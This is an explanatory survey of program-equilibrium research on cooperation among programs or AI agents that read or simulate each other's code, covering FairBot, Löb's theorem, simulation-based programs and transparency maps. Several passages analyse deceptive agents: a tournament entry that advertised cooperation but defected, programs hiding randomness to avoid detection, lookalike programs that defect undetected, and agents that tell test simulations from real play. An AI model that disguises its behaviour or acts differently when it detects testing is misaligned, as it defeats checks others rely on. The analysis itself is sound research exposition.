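Many of these equilibria favour one player. Suppose they agree that Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates 60% of the time. Alice averages 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and Bob averages 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. Alice accepts because Bob's program will always defect if she submits anything else. Bob could even lower his rate to one third, which would leave Alice with an average of 0. In other games, the theorem permits even worse outcomes, because it allows any punishment the base game makes possible.

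In Tennenholtz's model, each program randomises separately, so the players can't reach some fair compromises. Suppose Alice and Bob want to spend an evening together. Going to a concert together is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, going to a football match together is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. If they could toss one coin and both follow it, each would get 1.5 on average. When they randomise separately, they often end up in different places, and the highest equal payoff they can get is an average of 0.75 each.

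In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove a similar result for two players using more general conditional commitments. According to Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, their theorem covers correlated play, such as following a shared coin. Another difference is that the commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without one. Kalai and colleagues also show that a single set of simple commitment devices is enough to reach every feasible and individually rational payoff. Fortnow's own model allows more general programs than Tennenholtz's and discounts payoffs according to how long the programs run.

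These theorems assume that the players know one another's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* drops this assumption and lets players commit to revealing private information conditionally. It gives conditions under which they can still reach an efficient outcome.

### An extra space in the code

The copy-matching program is fragile. If Bob's version has one extra space or a different comment, both programs defect. They also defect if Alice writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and Bob writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but it is hard to see how companies that write complicated programs separately, perhaps years apart, would produce identical ones.

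Programs that look for a less exact match can be exploited. Filan once entered a tournament for short JavaScript programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read each other's code. Many entries cooperated with any program that contained a particular string announcing cooperation. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament, from around 2014, contained the right words but defected anyway.

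The definition of program equilibrium doesn't exclude fragile programs. It only requires that no player can gain by switching programs, and nobody gains by adding a space to theirs. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have an intuitive idea of robustness but no formal definition. Part of the difficulty is deciding how a robust program should treat small differences in behaviour, such as how much to punish a program that cooperates 95% of the time.

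Most later work tries to make programs respond to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. Some programs search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and others run it and observe the result.

### Programs that run each other

The obvious program of the second kind runs the other program with its own code as input and copies the result. This works well if Alice submits this program first and Bob can read it before he writes his, because he does best by cooperating with a program that copies him. But if both players submit it, each program keeps running the other and neither ever finishes, as with the two charity funds.

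In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with a small change. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

When two such programs meet, Alice's program usually runs Bob's, which usually runs Alice's again. Each run stops the chain with probability ε, so the chain eventually ends. The last program to run cooperates, the one that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start. So both programs always cooperate, even though each contains a random step.

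To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose Alice submits Oesterheld's program and Bob's program cooperates with probability *p* when it plays hers. It receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it also cooperates with probability *p* when Alice's program simulates it. Alice's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Bob gets 3 when Alice's program cooperates and gives up 1 when his own does, so he averages

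3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*

If ε is below 2/3, Bob's expected payoff increases with *p*, so he does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2. If ε is above 2/3, he does best by always defecting, because Alice's program will cooperate most of the time whatever he does.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states the same threshold for a game whose payoffs are all higher by 1. The two players can use different values of ε, and one of them can even set it to zero, because the chain ends as long as one program has a random step.

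A lower ε gives less away to defectors but makes the chain of simulations longer:

| ε | Average gain of a program that always defects | Average number of simulations between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 99 |

Oesterheld's program can be exploited, since it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε and loses ε on average. When two copies of the program meet, nearly all of their simulations are unnecessary because they always cooperate. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could recognise this case and skip the simulations.

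The program cooperates with any program that always cooperates against it, whatever that program's code. Oesterheld also proves that it cooperates with several programs that rely on proofs, though one cautious type among them must tolerate the program's occasional unconditional cooperation. The copy-matching program defects against all of these programs.

### Should a program cooperate with a pushover?

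Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that would have cooperated whatever its opponent did, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Filan called this "pretty sad" and pointed out that most things in the world aren't agents, so there is no reason to reward them for cooperating.

Oesterheld agreed that nobody should cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, but a program that always cooperates may be part of a larger plan if a strategic opponent submitted it. Suppose Bob picks a program at random from a list. The first always cooperates. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. If Alice's program defects against one program on the list, her payoff is 1 higher when Bob picks that program but 3 lower when he picks the next one.

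Whether this deters her depends on how likely Bob is to pick each program. Suppose he picks the first with probability ε, and each later program is less likely than the one before by a factor of 1 − ε. Defecting against any program on the list then loses Alice more than it gains her if 3(1 − ε) is greater than 1, which again means that ε is below 2/3. The list works like Oesterheld's program, except that Bob makes the random choice before he submits anything.

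Oesterheld conceded that a better program would exploit programs that cooperate no matter what, while still cooperating robustly with copies of itself. To do this, it would have to find out whether its own defection would change what the other program does. Filan noted that this requires checking two things about the opponent, which multiplies the number of simulations.

### From repeated games to programs

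Oesterheld's program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's random step corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to the previous round.

Oesterheld extends this to other two-player games. Any strategy for the repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move becomes a program for the game played once, and the program inherits properties of the strategy. For example, an opponent can exploit the program no more than it could exploit the strategy. But many useful strategies need more information. One repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it also depends on its own last move.

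With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each simulation leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one when ε is below ½, so the number of simulations tends to grow. At ε = 0.1, the process has a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

Simulating just one of the other players, chosen at random, doesn't always help. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example with three players. Bob and Carol can each give 3 to every player, themselves included, or keep 8. Alice can leave things as they are, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

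Bob gains 5 by keeping the 8. Carol can punish him by withholding her 3, and Alice can punish him by taking 3 from him. Either punishment alone is too small to deter him, but he loses 6 if both are applied. Suppose Alice's program simulates Bob's, and Bob's defects. Bob's program may have defected first, or it may be punishing Carol for defecting in a deeper simulation. Alice's program can't determine whether to punish Bob or Carol.

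### Shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving each program access to a whole history of play. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. It counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, in each earlier round. It removes numbers from the front of the list before passing it to the simulated programs, so their count is always lower and the process ends.

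A simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own, so it is in the same position as a player in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. It also has access to everyone's moves in every earlier round, so Alice's program can punish whoever defected first.

If the programs run every simulation separately, the number of simulations at least triples at each level when there are three players, and the expected running time is infinite if ε is small. But most of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the strategies are quick to compute.

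With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. This includes outcomes that require a shared coin, such as the fair choice between the concert and the football match. If a program uses a private source of randomness to avoid detection, the other programs see a special symbol in place of its action and can punish it.

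Without shared randomness, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to run off with the gold while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. It takes two lawyers to stop a thief, and if two pirates each hire one, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does.

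Suppose the first pirate's program steals with probability 3/4, and decides using a random number that stays the same in every round another program simulates. When each of the other two pirates' programs simulates the earlier rounds, the first pirate's program steals in all of them with probability 3/4, and otherwise in none. Without shared randomness, the two programs' results are independent of each other and of what the first pirate really does, so both find theft only 9/16 of the time. If the other pirates respond to theft by hiring lawyers, they often fail to do so together, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by stealing too, he averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 he gets by cooperating.

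If the programs shared their random numbers, the other two players would reach the same conclusion about whether the theft had happened, and they would nearly always be right. They could then hire their lawyers at the same time and limit the thief to 9.

This problem doesn't arise if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In such games, players can achieve the full range of payoffs strictly above the threat points without shared randomness. The Prisoner's Dilemma here is one example, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The game in which Alice punishes Bob or Carol is another. If Bob keeps the 8 with probability *q*, he gains 5*q* but loses at least 6*q*(1 − ε), so he is better off cooperating if ε is below 1/6.

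The longer memory also helps with two players. In a trust game from the same paper, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player then keeps either $4 or $2 and returns the rest. The new programs can sustain an equilibrium in which the first player sends the money and the second keeps $4 about half the time. The programs follow a shared sequence of $4 and $2 choices, so any departure shows up in the history. Oesterheld's earlier program can't sustain any equilibrium in which the first player sends the money and the second randomises, because it has access to only one move.

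Cooper and colleagues also show that other simulation-based programs can do somewhat better than theirs when there is no shared randomness. But they prove that no such program can reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Exactly which outcomes these programs can reach is an open question.

### Simulating both players at once

Players can jointly watch a simulation of their whole interaction, instead of having each program simulate the others. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that runs two AI agents' code against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma and shows both agents the result before they act.

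One simulation isn't enough to sustain cooperation. If the simulated agents don't watch a simulation themselves, any agent that does watch one knows it is real. Its choice can no longer affect the other agent, so it defects. The only equilibrium outcome is again mutual defection in the real game.

The device therefore has to be recursive. The simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device runs no simulation and the agents must act at once. An agent that has just watched 50 nested simulations could be real or in a simulation that other agents are watching.

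Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any of the simulations below them. If an agent defects, there is a 1% chance that it is real, in which case it gains 1. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and its defection makes the agents above it defect too, so the real agents get 0 each instead of 2. On average, defecting changes its payoff by 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97. Cooperation is an equilibrium at any refusal rate up to 2/3, the same threshold as for Oesterheld's program.

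Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. The folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply to it, and its equilibria include ones in which one agent extorts the other. Cooper and colleagues say their programs with shared randomness achieve the same effect without a central device.

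The agents are the players here, whereas in a program game the players are the people who submit the programs. The device, like the financial assistant's sandbox, works only if the agents can't tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem.

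## How can programs cooperate by proving facts about each other?

Programs that simulate each other need something to end the chain of simulations, such as a random step. A program can avoid the chain by working out what its opponent will do without running the opponent's code. This is easy when the code is simple. If a program's only instruction is to cooperate, reading it is enough to see that it will cooperate with everyone.

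*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for mathematical proofs about each other. Its simplest example, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. FairBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects, as long as everything it can prove is true.

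Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is hard to see because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both will fail to find a proof and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none at first gave the right answer for a valid reason. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a similar question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and about 95% expected defection after five minutes of discussion.

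### Löb's theorem

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A computer can check each step, so a program can search for a proof by checking every possible text in turn. FairBot uses Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers.

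Peano arithmetic can also express facts about proofs and programs. If we give every text its own number, then "this text is a proof of that statement" describes a relation between two numbers. Logicians write □P for the statement that P has a proof.

If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, then □P → P, which means "if P has a proof, then P is true", holds for every statement P. But by Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls this the trivial case.

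For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", Löb's theorem would give a proof that 0 = 1. Since 0 doesn't equal 1, the quoted sentence amounts to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, i.e. that Peano arithmetic is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that it is. Kurt Gödel had already proved this in his second incompleteness theorem.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

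Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Two facts follow directly from FairBot's code, and Peano arithmetic can prove both:

- □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one will.
- □B → A, for the same reason with the two programs exchanged.

Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then A and B each have a proof, so both programs cooperate. This shows that □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates.

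The theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument using a sentence Ψ: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof gives a second proof, which shows that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ itself, this proves that both programs will cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both programs will cooperate, they find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
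3. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the first two steps are a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 implies that both programs cooperate.

No step requires one program to retrace the other's search, so the expected infinite regress never starts.

There is no matching argument for mutual defection, although it looks equally consistent because both programs would defect if there were no proof of cooperation. FairBot responds only to proofs of cooperation, so a proof that both programs will defect wouldn't cause them to defect.

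Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses as its worked example. If Bob switches to a program that defects against Alice's FairBot, her program finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

Unlike the copy-matching program, FairBot doesn't need its opponent to have the same text. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages. Their proof systems can even contradict each other. For example, one can have an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other an axiom that it isn't. Both systems only need to be able to prove everything in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument above.

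Critch compares FairBot's situation to Newcomb's problem. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A causal decision theorist might say that either program would do better to defect, because changing its answer would not affect what the other prints. But FairBot never cooperates with a program that prints "defect", so no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

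### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot but could earn 3 by defecting. Oesterheld's simulation-based program had the same weakness. Barasz and colleagues think a good program should defect here, and they give a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would cooperate in return by infecting their friends. This would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

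Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in a stronger system, PA+1, that its opponent defects against DefectBot

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it is unexploitable.

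PrudentBot needs the stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires ruling out a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, because a system that contradicts itself can prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't rule this out, but PA+1 can, directly from its extra axiom. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic for both proofs, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

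Barasz and colleagues prove that a program can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it acts only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. The program then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with both. To treat them differently, it needs a further check, such as how its opponent treats DefectBot.

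No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, one can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot earns 0 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot earns 2. The researchers don't expect opponents like TrollBot to arise naturally.

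### Limits on proof length

These versions of FairBot and PrudentBot may have to search forever, so no computer can run them. Critch's FairBot stops searching once it has checked every proof of up to *k* characters. Researchers now call this program DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Limiting proof length seems to make the regress worse, because a proof of *k* characters is too short to describe a whole search through proofs of *k* characters. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let P(*k*) be a statement that depends on *k*, such as "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show that, for every *k*, P(*k*) is true if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then P(*k*) is true for every sufficiently large *k*.

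The theorem works because the argument about Ψ has nearly the same length for every *k*. Its length varies mainly because it contains the number *k*, and even a billion takes only ten digits to write. Once *k* is large enough, the argument fits within the limit of *k*, and two DupocBots cooperate. Their limits can differ as long as both are large enough. Critch extends this to a wide class of programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that their opponent will, provided they search for longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer.

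Cooperation doesn't have to be certain either. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. Two copies with *q* = 0.95 both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

### Why two CupodBots defect

Critch and colleagues also study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Against DefectBot, a CupodBot that can only check proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates, because no proof that DefectBot will defect is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

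Two CupodBots with a high limit defect against each other. Many readers of the paper expected CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot because it seems nicer. It defects only after proving that its opponent will defect too, so it never exploits anyone.

Two CupodBots defect against each other for the same reason that two DupocBots cooperate. If there were a short proof that both CupodBots defect, each would find it and defect. By Critch's version of Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists.

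Critch and colleagues warn that if two companies or other institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal, opening their records to each other could end the cooperation. In their view, the institutions should first adopt policies like DupocBot's, under which each cooperates once it knows that the other will. The two could then exchange inspection records and sign a self-fulfilling statement predicting that both will cooperate. This is only an analogy, because institutions don't search through formal proofs. Critch and colleagues also leave open whether a proof could refer to itself as directly as the signed statement does.

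### A program against its mirror image

Critch and colleagues couldn't determine what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs are mirror images, with cooperation and defection swapped, which suggests that they act in opposite ways. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument isn't a proof, because swapping the actions in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof system. A fact about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching fact about defection, so one program's search could succeed while the other's failed.

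Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem in November 2026 with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add a symbol for each action to Peano arithmetic, along with an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof keeps every step valid and leaves the length unchanged. So a statement has a proof of at most *k* characters exactly when the same statement with the symbols swapped has one.

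Now suppose the two programs play each other with the same limit:

- DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot.
- CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot.

These statements are symmetric, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate. This can't happen, because the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1.

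The result holds for every limit. The same symmetry shows that any program and its mirror image take opposite actions against each other. But Duclaux and colleagues have proved this only for their own system, and in another system the mirror image of a short proof might be longer.

With a high limit, the row program earns the following against each opponent:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
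|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

CooperateBot and CupodBot both cooperate with DupocBot, but only CooperateBot gets cooperation in return. DupocBot can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates only because it fails to find a proof that DupocBot will defect, and DupocBot finds no proof of that failure within its limit.

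### Checking the results by computer

Duclaux and colleagues wrote all of these results in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. They formalised the proof system, the limited version of Löb's theorem, the mirror-image argument and the outcomes of games among twelve programs. The code is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months to write. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but because Lean checks the proofs, a reader only has to examine ten basic definitions and the statements of the theorems.

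About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs without the verifications becoming too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of a verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, that the verification's length grows no faster than a fixed power of the proof's length, and show that this is enough for the limited version of Löb's theorem.

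They also found a mistake in the earlier paper about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and otherwise cooperates. With a high enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program, but Critch and colleagues had set an exercise whose answer was that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

The mistake comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID will defect. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" follows in a few more steps, because "I cooperate" is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. So a short proof that DIMCID will defect causes it to defect, whatever its opponent does.

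A related program, CIMCIC, gets a better result. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate if it does. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot.

### Proving that a search fails

The twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program's game against its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of them. The other nine outcomes depend on how many characters it takes to prove that another program's search fails.

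For example, CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates with it. If DupocBot can prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, both programs cooperate. Otherwise DupocBot defects and earns 3. But DupocBot's proof has to show, in at most *k* characters, that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails.

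A proof that a search fails doesn't always fit within the search's own limit. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof that it defects fits within its limit.

In general, the difficulty is to prove that the system contains no proof of a contradiction in at most *n* characters. The system can always prove this for any particular *n* by checking every text up to that length. Logicians know that the shortest such proof has at least *n*^ε characters, for some fixed ε greater than zero, but they don't know whether about *n* characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem, and show that about *n* characters would be enough if DupocBot could find its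 proof about CupodTrollBot within its limit. A DupocBot with a far higher limit than its opponent's would find the proof, because its limit would allow the exhaustive check.

PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Without a limit it can rely on PA+1, but with a limit it needs a proof short enough to find. Critch and colleagues asked whether a limited PrudentBot exists, and Duclaux and colleagues built one. It cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies if the proofs it needs fit within its limit, and otherwise defects against both. Nobody yet knows whether it can cooperate with itself.

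### Practical limits

The search that Critch and colleagues describe goes through every possible text in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of 20 characters, too many for any computer to check. Duclaux and colleagues therefore worked out the programs' outcomes by proving how the programs behave, without running them.

Löb's theorem applies regardless of the order in which a program searches for proofs, so a programmer can put likely proofs first. If two DupocBots start with the known proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so this works best if programmers agree on standards, and relying on standards loses some of FairBot's flexibility. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer. Oesterheld's simulation-based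 program needs no proof search at all.

FairBot also doesn't determine which agreement players should reach. In the choice between the concert and the football match, programs that search for proofs of an acceptable outcome would still need a way to choose between the two. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural versions of FairBot for such games leave this bargaining problem unsolved.

The largest obstacle may be finding suitable opponents, since they must reliably exchange source code, and that code must be simple enough for somebody to prove what it will do. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot won't cooperate with a program made of "spaghetti code", code too tangled to analyse efficiently, even if that program would have cooperated. They see this as an incentive to write programs that others can understand. But a modern AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers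 that nobody wrote by hand, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and such models.

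## How much must a reader see, and how can it trust what it sees?

A program that searches for proofs about its opponent needs the opponent's exact code. Two AI agents will often have much less information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a transparency map, a rule that determines what one program learns about another. When Bob submits a program, the map turns it into a belief, which assigns a probability to each program he might have submitted. Alice's program receives this belief instead of Bob's code.

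If the map always gives probability 1 to the program Bob submitted, Alice's program has full information, as in an ordinary program game. If the map produces the same belief whatever Bob submits, her program gets no information about his, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. Duclaux and colleagues assume a designer can control the map, for example by limiting what AI agents can find out about one another.

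### Deviations that nobody can see

Alice has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing the information Bob's program receives about it. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be another program that gives Bob's program the same information and takes that action when it receives that belief.

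Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes of a program equilibrium are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. (This covers equilibria in which nobody randomises.) The proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs are in equilibrium, and they play *a* and *b*.
2. Let *x* be a best response to *b*. Alice can submit another program that looks the same to Bob's program but plays *x* on the belief it receives.
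3. Bob's program still receives the same belief, so it still plays *b*. His program hasn't changed either, so Alice's new program receives the same belief as her old one and plays *x*.
4. Alice can't gain by switching programs in equilibrium, so *a* must be as good against *b* as *x* is. It is therefore a best response too.
5. The same argument shows that *b* is a best response to *a*, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

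Conversely, programs that simply play the actions of such an equilibrium are still in equilibrium, whatever the transparency map.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Alice can swap a cooperative program for one that looks identical but defects, and Bob's program will go on cooperating. The same thing happens if Bob can only test her program and that program can distinguish his tests from the real game.

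However, the condition is hard to meet. With two actions, it requires every program to have at least one lookalike, so it fails if the other side can always recognise even one program.

### An experiment with eight programs

The theorem doesn't predict what happens when players can see some deviations but not others. Duclaux and colleagues therefore computed the equilibria for a small set of programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, and CupodBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will. The other four simulate their opponent against simple programs:

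- TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot cooperates if its opponent defects against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

With full transparency, there are 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all the others can be built. They form three connected components. In the first, which contains 16 of them, both players always cooperate and each get 2. In the second, which contains four, both always defect and each get 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player picks at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

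In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Suppose Bob submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DupocBot with probability 1/9. If Alice submits DefectBot, she gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, an average of 2. If she submits OBot, she gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot, which also averages 2. She also gets 2 by cooperating, so she has no reason to switch. If Bob shifted any probability from DupocBot to the other two, DefectBot or OBot would average more than 2.

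Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of programs to see which equilibrium they would reach. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than the average grew as a share of the population. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

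### Lowering the transparency

For partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues built the beliefs from two measures of program similarity, giving more probability to programs that resemble the one submitted. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs act differently. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its length.

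A program cooperates if its belief gives a total probability of at least its caution parameter to opponents it would cooperate with. Suppose, for example, that each additional difference in behaviour divides a program's probability by about 2.7. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, it then receives a belief that gives 67% to DupocBot and spreads the rest over the other seven programs. The programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of 77%, so it cooperates with its copy if its caution is 0.7 but defects if it is 0.8.

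The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a level of 0.48 is worth about 1.4 of those questions. The table gives the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
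| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, where they keep cycling and both sides cooperate about 20% of the time. Programs with a caution of 1 need certainty, which only full transparency provides.

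These thresholds depend on how crudely the programs use their information as well as on how much of it they get. Deviations are detectable in principle at any transparency above zero, because no two of the eight programs act alike against all eight opponents, so each produces a slightly different belief under the behavioural measure. A program that examined its belief closely enough could identify its opponent from even a faint signal, but these programs only check whether a total passes a cut-off.

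They also depend on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency analysis with sets of seven, ten and twelve programs. Every population still reached full cooperation with the sets of seven and twelve, but only 97.5% did with the set of ten. The set of ten included a program that helps DefectBot survive because it cooperates with every program except DupocBot. The thresholds in the table come only from the eight-program set.

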